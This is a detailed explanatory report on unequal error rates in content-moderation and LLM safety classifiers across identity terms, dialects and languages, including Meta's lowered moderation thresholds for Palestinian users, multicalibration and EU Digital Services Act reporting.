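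After the ruling, the Commission advised insurers that they could still use genuine risk factors that correlate with sex. For instance, they could charge more for a car with a powerful engine, even though more men drive such cars. Normalisation without demographic labels is similar because it relies on facial features rather than group membership. If the correction still disadvantaged one ethnic group, the operator would have to justify it as indirect discrimination, which is much easier than defending a threshold chosen by race.

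## Error gaps in content moderation classifiers

Classifiers that moderate text can also make more mistakes with some groups than with others. These mistakes are harder to measure than false matches because people disagree about which posts are harmful.

### From a post to a flag

A platform sends each post to a classifier, which scores it for each kind of harm it covers, such as hate or violence. The platform chooses a threshold and what to do with posts that score above it, such as deleting them, restricting who can see them or sending them to a human moderator. Some platforms ask people to check only the posts that score close to the threshold, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025).

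A chatbot's developer can use a classifier to check the user's prompt before the chatbot answers it, and then to check the reply before the user sees it. Many of these classifiers are themselves language models, including Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard. They read the text and answer "safe" or "unsafe", or sometimes "yes" or "no". The probabilities the model gives to the two answers provide a score:

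score = P(unsafe) / [P(unsafe) + P(safe)]

Taking the more probable answer is the same as using a threshold of 0.5.

The false positive rate here is the share of harmless items the classifier flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful items it fails to flag. Both are usually measured in whole percentages, not in the tiny fractions common in face recognition.

### Three meanings of "group"

In face recognition, testers assign each photograph to the group of the person in it. In content moderation, a post can be connected with a group because it mentions the group, a member wrote it, or it is in the group's language or dialect. If a gay man in Kingston writes a post in Jamaican English about Muslims, a tester could reasonably count it under sexual orientation, religion or dialect.

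A classifier can be fair in one of these senses and unfair in another. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that chatbots refused more requests when users said they were Black, but not when their dialect only implied it.

The two kinds of error also harm different people. Wrongly flagging a harmless post about Muslims silences its author, who may not be Muslim, while missing a hateful post harms the Muslims who read it.

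### Identity words

Jigsaw, a Google unit that built the widely used toxicity classifier Perspective, published the first founding study of these error gaps. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

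The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About one comment in ten was toxic, so about 60% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The classifier had learned a real pattern in its data, but it also applied that pattern to people who were describing themselves. Here too, a difference in base rates led to a difference in false positives.

To measure the problem, the researchers put about 50 identity words into template sentences, such as "I am a [word]" and "I hate all [word]". This gave them 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. They set the threshold where the false positive rate and miss rate were equal on ordinary comments. Then they added up how far each word's error rate was from the overall rate.

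They also retrained the classifier with 4,620 extra harmless passages containing the affected words. This reduced the total gap in false positives by 29% and in misses by 16%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help. The templates are much simpler than real arguments, though, so the improvement on a real website could be smaller.

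### Five measures that need no threshold

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed five measures that compare comments mentioning a group with all other comments, which they call the background. Suppose a classifier gives eight comments these scores:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the group | 0.4, 0.7 | 0.75, 0.9 |
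| Background | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.8 |

No single threshold sorts all eight comments correctly. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the harmless comment that scores 0.7, and at 0.72 it misses the toxic one that scores 0.6.

The first three measures are versions of AUROC, the share of harmless-toxic pairs in which the toxic comment scores higher:

| Measure | Comments compared | Value in the example |
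|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Harmless and toxic, both mentioning the group | 1, as all four pairs are in the right order |
| BPSN AUC | Harmless mentioning the group, toxic background | 0.75, as 0.7 is above 0.6 |
| BNSP AUC | Toxic mentioning the group, harmless background | 1 |
| Negative average equality gap | Harmless mentioning the group, harmless background | 0.5 |
| Positive average equality gap | Toxic mentioning the group, toxic background | 0.25 |

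A low BPSN AUC suggests false positives for the group, and a low BNSP AUC suggests false negatives. Each equality gap is the chance that a comment mentioning the group scores above a background comment with the same label, minus one half. It is zero when neither set tends to score higher. In the example, harmless comments about the group always score higher than harmless background comments, so the gap is at its maximum of 0.5.

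Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare the first and sixth versions of Perspective. On template sentences, the first version's BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, so a harmless sentence with that word usually scored higher than a toxic sentence without it. In the sixth version, which Jigsaw had retrained using Dixon and colleagues' method, the figure was 0.91. The figure for "gay" rose from 0.57 to 0.84.

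They also collected 1.8 million real comments, 450,000 of them labelled for the identities they mentioned. On this data, the new version did better mainly on short comments, which made up most of the data Jigsaw had added. Its results did not improve on comments about Black people, because Jigsaw had added no harmless examples of such comments.

### African American English

In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two large collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. They used each tweet's vocabulary to estimate whether its dialect was African American English or English more typical of white users.

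With the first collection, the classifier wrongly labeled 46.3% of African American English tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of tweets in white-aligned English. With the second, it wrongly labeled 26.0% of African American English tweets and 4.5% of white-aligned English tweets as abusive.

The 46.3% figure comes from an unusual sample. The classifier got 94.3% of the African American English tweets in that test right, which is possible only if annotators had labelled at least 88% of them offensive. The collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, so the rate for everyday tweets could be quite different.

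Sap and colleagues therefore also ran the first classifier on tweets from other sources. On average, it gave tweets in African American English a 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. When they grouped tweets by the race that users reported in a survey, the averages were 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people. The gap between races was smaller than the gap between dialects, presumably because many African Americans often tweet in standard English.

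Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found similar bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets, so the problem was not limited to one dataset (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019).

### Current systems, by identity mentioned

Hartmann and colleagues tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. On ToxiGen, a collection of largely machine-written sentences about minorities, Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless sentences but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. Its AUROC was a respectable 83%, so a high threshold probably caused many of the misses.

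Some services did badly with particular groups. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were harmless, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185. On sentences about LGBTQ people, Microsoft's service had an AUROC of 49%, no better than guessing. This version of AUROC mixes sentences about the group with an equal number from the whole collection. OpenAI's service scored between 82% and 93% for every group on ToxiGen, but only 72% for LGBTQ people on real comments.

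Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three safety classifiers built on language models: Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. They used the classifiers' own safe-or-unsafe answers on sentences from the web, counting Qwen3Guard's third answer, "controversial", as unsafe. These are the shares they flagged:

| Sentences that mention | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
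|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Cisgender people | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Western Europeans | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central Americans | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

Some of the sentences were harmful, so the rates in the table are not false positive rates. Every sentence had also been caught by at least one of the filters that developers use to clean training data. One filter, a list of sexual words, caught 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, so many of those may have been pornographic. The table is good evidence that the classifiers flag sentences about some groups more often, but weak evidence that the extra flags are errors.

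*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a larger comparison, measures both kinds of error for four safety classifiers on about 200 items from each of six test sets, again using the classifiers' own answers. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Because Hu doesn't break down the results by group or dialect, a developer choosing between these classifiers can compare their overall error rates much more easily than their fairness.

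### Current systems, by dialect

The best recent data on dialect concern prompts for image generators. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in standard American English and had a language model rewrite them in five other dialects. They tested OpenAI's Moderation API, using its yes-or-no decisions, and NSFW-T, an open classifier from 2022, at a threshold of 0.5:

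| Dialect | OpenAI, false positives | OpenAI, misses | NSFW-T, false positives | NSFW-T, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 0.2% | 70.0% | 15.6% | 28.4% |
| African American | 0.1% | 73.1% | 32.4% | 11.9% |
| Chicano | 0.2% | 71.8% | 43.8% | 23.9% |
| Singaporean | 0.3% | 71.5% | 21.3% | 25.9% |
| Indian | 0.2% | 70.2% | 15.7% | 30.6% |
| Jamaican | 0.2% | 74.6% | 8.0% | 26.8% |

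NSFW-T produces more false positives and fewer misses on African American English than on standard English, much like the pattern for group B in the toy example. But it makes fewer errors of both kinds on Jamaican English than on standard English, so dialect speakers don't always fare worse.

OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged at most six of the 2,400 harmless prompts in any dialect, too few to reveal a gap. It missed slightly more of the harmful prompts in most dialects. This may suit a dialect speaker who wants fewer refusals, but it gives less protection to anyone the images might harm.

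Unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain NSFW-T's false positives. When Kim and colleagues added typos that altered the text about as much as the dialects did, its false positive rate changed by less than half a percentage point. However, the classifier may be reacting partly to a caricature of a dialect, because a language model rewrote the prompts and no native speakers checked them. Some of the rewriting looks crude. In one example, a skateboarder's "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff".

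### Current systems, by language

Kim and colleagues also translated their prompts into German and Arabic. OpenAI's classifier missed 68.1% of harmful prompts in standard German and 72.3% in standard Arabic, close to the 70.0% for English. It missed 75.9% in Bavarian and 74.8% in Egyptian Arabic. An operator that tested only the standard languages would have overlooked the largest gap, between standard German and Bavarian. False positive rates were below 0.5% in all four varieties.

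For classifiers of chatbot replies, *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of harmful items caught. Higher is better:

| Classifier | English | Spanish | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 69.7 | 67.2 | 62.8 | 62.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.4 | 55.3 | 56.0 | 46.8 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 74.5 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 44.4 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 51.3 | 46.8 | 46.9 | 43.6 |
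| PolyGuard (7B) | 77.7 | 71.8 | 70.4 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B, strict setting) | 78.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 | 77.2 |

PolyGuard's developers created the test, so it may overstate PolyGuard's performance. It has about 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies in 17 languages, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026). F1 also doesn't distinguish the two kinds of error, so WildGuard's low score in Arabic could mean that it misses harmful replies, flags harmless ones, or both.

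Chatbot safeguards show a similar but milder pattern. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (January 2026) reports a testing exercise in which safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English, especially against attempts to bypass them.

### Have the gaps shrunk?

Some newer classifiers have smaller error gaps, but not all do. Perspective's later version handled identity words much better than its first, and Qwen3Guard performs almost equally well in every language in the table. However, Llama Guard 4 has a 20-point gap between English and Arabic, compared with 7 points for Llama Guard 3.

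It is hard to say whether newer classifiers have a smaller dialect gap. The 37-point gap in Sap and colleagues' research classifier and the negligible gap in false positives from OpenAI's service come from different kinds of text, and OpenAI's service also flags very little of the harmful material. A fair comparison would run old and new classifiers on the same posts.

That will soon be impossible for Perspective. It is still running in early December 2026, but its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will stay active only until 31 December.

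### When the labels are wrong

Whether a post is hateful depends on the platform's policy and on the people who apply it, so a classifier's error rates are measured against someone's labels. Face recognition is different because two photographs either show the same person or don't, and a tester can usually find the answer in records.

If annotators mislabel one dialect more than another, an unfair classifier can score better than a fair one. Suppose a tester has 1,000 posts in each of two dialects, and 100 posts in each dialect are hateful under the platform's policy. The annotators label all the hateful posts correctly, but they misunderstand the second dialect and also label 200 of its harmless posts as hateful. A classifier that copies the annotators exactly will have no measured errors in either dialect, although it wrongly flags 22% of the harmless posts in the second. A classifier that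 follows the policy exactly will appear to miss two-thirds of the hateful posts in the second dialect and none in the first.

Sap and colleagues found evidence that annotators make this kind of mistake. They asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could be offensive to anyone, using the same tweets under three sets of instructions. With no extra information, 42.5% of ratings of tweets in African American English were yes. This fell to 33.1% when the researchers pointed out the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race.

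This doesn't prove the lower figure is correct, because three-quarters of the workers were white, and some workers may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But if the original labels were too harsh, the 46.3% false positive rate is probably too low. It leaves out harmless tweets that annotators had wrongly labelled offensive, and the classifier had learned to flag tweets like those.

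Labels can also create a gap where none exists. If annotators overlook coded hatred, some posts labelled harmless are really hateful. Let m be their share. If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', then

measured false positive rate = (1 − m) × true false positive rate + m × hit rate

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts and catches 80% of hateful ones, whichever group they mention. If m, the share of posts labeled harmless that are actually hateful, is 2% for one group and 10% for another, the measured false positive rates are 6.5% and 12.5%. The second rate is almost twice the first because annotators missed more of the hateful posts about that group, and the classifier's correct flags on those posts are counted as false positives.

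### How much annotators disagree

Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 if annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. In a study by Sap and colleagues, annotators had a kappa of 0.48 on whether a tweet could offend anyone and 0.30 on whether it offended them personally.

Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students decide whether to remove each of 500 web sentences. The students agreed on 85%, but the kappa was only 0.46, because they kept most sentences and would have agreed on about 72% by chance. They would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that the safety classifiers flagged. That figure overstates how often the classifiers are wrong in general, since the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students were also deciding what to keep in a document collection, not what a chatbot should say.

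A clear policy seems to help labelers agree. When Hu gave two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the written policy for each of 150 test items, their labels matched each other with a kappa of 0.92 and matched the original labels with a kappa nearly as high. But two models can agree because they share a bias, so their agreement is not evidence that the labels are fair to every group.

Safety classifiers follow different policies. Llama Guard 3 puts heavy weight on privacy and intellectual property, and its agreement with Qwen3Guard was low (kappa 0.30). The same classifier scores could produce equal error rates across groups under one company's policy and unequal rates under another's.

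Testers often leave out difficult cases to reduce disagreement among annotators. Hu excluded ToxiGen sentences with a middling toxicity rating, and Hartmann and colleagues based some of their overall results only on sentences on which all annotators agreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it can hide a gap between groups. If one group's posts more often contain slurs that its members have reclaimed, annotators will disagree about more of its posts, and the test will leave out many of the posts the classifier is most likely to get wrong.

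### Tests that change one thing at a time

Hartmann and colleagues point out that comparing error rates between groups assumes that the labels are right and that each group's posts are equally hard to classify. They therefore also ran a test that changes only the identity word in a sentence and compares the scores. Dixon and colleagues' templates and Kim and colleagues' rewritten prompts work similarly. Each rewritten prompt keeps the original's label, so harsher labelling of dialect can't explain why NSFW-T flagged so many harmless prompts in African American English.

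Changing only the group term in a post and comparing the classifier's scores gives the strongest evidence of unequal treatment, but only if the change doesn't otherwise alter the post's meaning. Replacing "woman" with "man" in "a woman's place is in the kitchen" turns a familiar insult into an odd remark, and a good classifier should score the two differently. A reclaimed slur may have no equivalent word to substitute, so someone still has to decide whether the post breaks the rules.

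## Whether moderation thresholds should differ by language or community

Meta, which owns Instagram, has used a stricter moderation setting for one population. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* that managers made the automatic filters stricter, then tightened them again only for the Palestinian territories.

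Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* summarises the Journal's story and gives the thresholds. Meta had been acting on comments that its system rated at least 80% likely to break the rules. It cut the threshold to 40% in the region, which had the desired effect in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt. It then cut the threshold to 25% for Palestinians, so a comment that scored 30% would have been hidden if a Palestinian posted it but left visible if it came from Egypt.

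Meta does not appear to have published these figures, but it has confirmed the measure. The BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories* cites leaked messages in which an engineer warned that the order could introduce a new bias against Palestinian users. Meta replied that it had to respond to a "spike in hateful content" from the territories. It said it had since reversed its wartime policy changes but did not say when.

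### What a threshold of 25% did

Meta has not published how many comments it wrongly hid, but the thresholds allow a rough estimate. The second cut extended hiding to comments that scored between 25% and 40%. If the scores were accurate probabilities of a violation, 60% to 75% of those comments were harmless.

A threshold also implies a view of how bad each error is. Let W be the harm of hiding a harmless comment and M the harm of leaving up a violation. Hiding a comment that has probability p of breaking the rules does more good than harm when

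p × M > (1 − p) × W

so the best threshold is W / (W + M). A threshold of 80% makes sense if a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed violation. At 40% it is two-thirds as bad, and at 25% only a third as bad. War could justify a lower threshold for everyone, since incitement becomes more dangerous. But the extra cut for Palestinians implies that wrongly hiding their comments mattered half as much, relative to a miss, as wrongly hiding their neighbours' comments.

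According to Ynetnews, Meta's spokesperson said that Palestinians were posting more comments that broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold to match its results elsewhere. Meta's tools did struggle with Palestinian Arabic, and it could instead have defended the cut by showing that its classifier gave violations in the dialect misleadingly low scores.

Matching results in this way can be very costly for people who follow the rules. Suppose harmless and violating comments have bell-shaped score distributions 2.5 standard deviations apart, in both of two regions. In 10,000 comments from each region:

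| Region and threshold | Violations left up | Harmless comments hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of comments violate, higher threshold | 80 | about 120 |
| 10% violate, same higher threshold | 400 | about 110 |
| 10% violate, lower threshold | 80 | about 1,230 |

The lower threshold leaves readers in both regions with the same number of violations. But a harmless comment in the second region is 11 times as likely to be removed as one in the first, only because other people in the second region break the rules more often.

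In *Al-Shifa Hospital*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, says the company also lowered its thresholds for removing graphic violence in content from Israel and Gaza, whatever the language. It says the same about hate speech, incitement and bullying in a companion decision. The lower thresholds made Meta less likely to miss violations but more likely to remove harmless posts.

One of the removed posts was a video of dead and injured people, including children, near Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza, with a caption condemning the attack. Meta restored the video with a warning screen after the Board took up the case. The Board accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but not the removal of graphic footage that people share to raise awareness of possible war crimes. As of 11 December 2023, two months after the 7 October attack, Meta had still not restored the old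 thresholds.

### The 2022 review of Arabic and Hebrew moderation

Meta already had evidence that its Arabic moderation was unreliable. In September 2022, the consultancy BSR published a review of Meta's conduct during the fighting of May 2021. BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user, and had left up more Hebrew content that broke the rules. It found several cases of unintentional bias but no intentional bias.

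Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, which in an automatic system has the same effect as a threshold that no Hebrew post can reach. The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, partly because it was trained on decisions by reviewers who did not understand the dialect well. Arabic posts were also more likely to fall under Meta's rules on terrorist organisations, which carry heavy penalties and partly reflect US law.

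The review could not compare false positive rates, because nobody had measured how often posts in each language broke the rules. Arabic speakers might have had more wrongful removals per user partly because they posted more about the conflict. Still, changing a threshold would not have fixed the causes BSR identified. A higher threshold for Arabic would have reduced wrongful removals but left up more incitement, and Hebrew posts had no scores to apply a threshold to.

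Meta said it launched a Hebrew classifier after the review, according to The Intercept (2023). In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) said that since November 2024 it had sent Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand their dialect. It expects fewer errors as a result, but gave no error rates before or after the change. Meta also dropped a recommendation to track hateful content by the group attacked. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether Meta misses more antisemitic posts or more anti-Arab posts.

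### Thresholds by language

Setting a separate threshold for each language can correct for scores that mean different things in different languages. Suppose 80% of English posts that score 0.8 break the rules, but only 60% of Arabic posts with that score do. A platform that wants to be 80% sure before removing a post should use a higher threshold in Arabic. It can find that threshold by having fluent reviewers label a random sample of posts at each score level.

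Measuring a moderation classifier's error rates for one language or community takes far less data than measuring them for one group in face recognition. The rule of 30 calls for at least 30 errors, so about 3,000 harmless posts are enough for a rough estimate of a 1% false positive rate. Measuring misses is harder. If one post in 200 breaks the rules and the classifier misses a tenth of those, a random sample needs about 60,000 posts to contain 30 misses.

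The platform can also usually identify a post's language without guessing anything about its author. Language is not a protected characteristic in the main British and American discrimination statutes, although European human rights law lists it.

However, language can stand in for ethnicity. In Israel and the Palestinian territories, separate thresholds for Arabic and Hebrew would mostly separate Arabs from Jews. A platform would then have to justify putting one group at a disadvantage. It could do this much more easily with labelled samples showing that the scores were misleading than with a count of each group's violations. A single Arabic threshold could also suit Egyptian posts but not Palestinian ones.

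Posts in two languages also complicate per-language thresholds. For transparency reports, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) assigns a post to the language of the part that breaks the rules. If a German video has English subtitles and only the subtitles are illegal, the video counts as English. This rule works once someone has found the violation, but a classifier's threshold has to be chosen before anyone knows whether there is one.

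Users could exploit differences between thresholds by writing in the language with the most lenient one, or by adding enough of that language to confuse the language detector. The platform could score each language in a post separately and act if any part reaches the threshold for its language. But a harmless bilingual post would then have two chances of a false positive. If each chance is 1% and the errors are independent, the post has about a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged.

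These are reasons to use language thresholds cautiously, but they don't justify rejecting them. A shared threshold has the same problem with dialects, and it also leaves known errors in the scores uncorrected.

### Thresholds by author

Thresholds based on a user's ethnicity or religion are much harder to defend. The platform would have to record or guess these traits for everyone who posts, and it could remove one person's post while leaving up an identical post by someone else. Meta's 25% threshold came close to being based on ethnicity, because most people who post from the Palestinian territories are Palestinian.

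A post's meaning can depend on who wrote it, as with a slur that a group has reclaimed. But a member of the group can also use the slur as an insult, and an outsider can quote it to condemn it. The surrounding conversation is usually better evidence of what the post means, and a classifier can use it without knowing anyone's race.

Better training avoids the need to label authors by group. But the harmless examples Jigsaw added to its training data helped only the groups they covered, so the developer still has to know which groups need more examples.

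### Calibration across overlapping groups

A technique called multicalibration corrects the scores for many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed it in *Multicalibration* (2018). Like FairCal, it aims for probabilities that are approximately correct within each group, but here the developer chooses the groups and they can overlap. A post can belong at once to "Arabic", "mentions religion" and "Arabic and mentions religion". This matters because a score can be right for each broad group and wrong where they meet. Suppose 400 posts all score 60%:

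| | Mentions religion | Doesn't mention religion |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 40 of 100 violate | 80 of 100 violate |
| English | 80 of 100 violate | 40 of 100 violate |

The violation rate is 60% in each row and each column, so separate checks by language and by topic would show no error. Yet the score is 20 points too high for Arabic posts about religion and 20 points too low for English posts about religion, which a separate threshold for each language could not fix.

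The basic algorithm looks for a group and a score level where the stated probability is wrong by more than a set tolerance. It shifts those predictions to the correct average and repeats the search. If the affected posts are a share w of the total and their predictions are off by d, the shift lowers the mean squared error by w × d². The error can't fall below zero, so the algorithm must eventually stop if it ignores very small sets of posts.

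The platform can then apply one probability threshold to everyone. If it defines the groups by the content of posts, it doesn't need to know who wrote them.

The practical gains from multicalibration depend on the classifier. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues tested it on tabular data, images and text. It added little to models that were already well calibrated overall, because they tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too. It helped more with poorly calibrated models and with large vision and language models. A platform should therefore try ordinary calibration first and check the results by group.

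Multicalibration also inherits the errors in its labels. If reviewers misread Palestinian Arabic, the corrected scores will reproduce their mistakes. It does not equalise false positive rates either. The impossibility theorems show that a calibrated classifier generally cannot do this when groups break the rules at different rates.

### Equal false positive rates, unequal precision

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of violating posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones in each of two communities. In the first, 5% of posts break the rules, and in the second 0.5% do. Out of 100,000 posts from each:

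| | Violating posts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First community | 5,000 | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
| Second community | 500 | 450 | 995 | 31% |

A harmless post has the same chance of removal in both communities. But most removals in the second community are mistakes, so someone who looked only at removed posts there might reasonably suspect bias.

As with the police watchlist, raising the second community's threshold to equalise precision would probably make things worse. If scores follow a bell curve, the classifier would catch only 66% of violations there, and harmless posts in the first community would be 14 times as likely to be removed as those in the second. If most flags in the second community are wrong, sending them to a fluent reviewer is better than deleting the posts automatically.

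Meta has published the precision of its removals since late 2025. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. These global averages can hide very poor results in a small community. If 1% of removals came from a community with 31% precision, the other 99% would need only 91.6% precision for the average to be 91%.

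The average also doesn't show how many people Meta wrongly silences. Meta's *False Positive Volume* explains that mistakes rise with the number of removals even if precision stays the same. In early 2025 Meta raised its automatic thresholds, the opposite of what it did in 2023, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Bullying and violent content became slightly more common on Facebook over the same period, but Meta attributed this partly to a rise in sharing, so it is weak evidence of harm from the higher thresholds.

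### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million users in the EU, must break these figures down by official language. When platforms restrict a user's content, they must also tell the user whether they used automation.

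Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a standard European Commission template to report the accuracy, precision and recall of each moderation system. (Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, and recall is another name for the hit rate.) They are also asked to describe, "where possible", how errors vary between groups such as demographic categories. The template doesn't set a maximum error rate or require equal rates across languages. Platforms need only describe a system's settings qualitatively, so they don't have to publish its thresholds.

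Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first standardised reports from eight platforms, for the second half of 2025. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest did neither. Some of the overall figures look strange:

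| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

YouTube's systems caught only about one violation in 670, but their accuracy is high because almost all content is harmless. A system that removed nothing would also be right nearly every time.

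If a platform calculated all three figures on the same posts, they also reveal what share v of those posts broke the rules. With precision p and recall r,

accuracy = 1 − v × [(1 − r) + r × (1 − p) / p]

For YouTube, v is about 1%, but for X it is about 75%. X presumably tested its systems mostly on posts that people or software had already flagged, so its recall can't be compared with YouTube's. Snapchat's figures can't all come from a single set of posts, because its precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 89%. Snapchat may have averaged results from different systems or countries.

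The reports are therefore weak evidence of whether a platform treats languages fairly. They need not cover Arabic or Hebrew, the two languages in BSR's review, because neither is an official EU language. They also don't separate dialects, though error rates can differ more between dialects than between languages. A regulator could learn much more by requiring platforms to report the threshold, along with false positive and miss rates on a random sample of posts in each widely used language.

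### Appeals and human review

Someone whose post a platform removes is usually better off than someone a police face search wrongly identifies. They know what they wrote, the platform normally notifies them, and it can restore the post. In two years, platforms reversed almost 50 million moderation decisions in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

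Users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved. Users presumably appeal when they think they have a good case, so this figure is not an estimate of how often platforms are wrong.

People harmed by a missed violation can appeal too. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says the centre accepts disputes about content that platforms left up as well as content they removed. In face recognition, the victim of a crime has no similar way to challenge a search that failed to find the offender.

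But an appeal is useful only if someone reconsiders the decision. Meta automatically rejected the appeal over the Al-Shifa video because its classifiers were highly confident that the post broke the rules. Human Rights Watch documented more than 300 cases in late 2023 in which users could not appeal because the system malfunctioned. Meta also told the group that users outside the EU could not appeal when it left their posts up but showed them to fewer people. Those users may never learn of the restriction, just as people may never learn that their face came up in a police search.

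Human reviewers also need to understand the posts they judge. A police officer can check a passer-by's identity documents, but a moderator who doesn't know the dialect has nothing similar to consult. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) cites an internal Facebook document that said moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. This figure probably describes a sample of flagged posts, since it seems too high to be the rate for all inoffensive Arabic posts, but it suggests that human review did little to correct the classifier.

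Even a successful appeal may come too late for a post about an air raid. Users who didn't appeal in 2021 kept the penalties from wrongful removals, which could limit how many people saw their later posts. In 2023 Meta withheld such penalties when it automatically removed copies of videos it had already judged to break the rules. It would make sense to withhold them too for any removal caused only by a temporarily lower threshold.

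Lower thresholds also strain reviewers most when they are busiest. BSR found that Meta's caseload rose up to tenfold on peak days in May 2021, and that Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew speakers to cope. In such a crisis, a platform could put a warning screen over borderline graphic posts, as the Oversight Board preferred for the Al-Shifa video, and automatically remove only posts with high scores.
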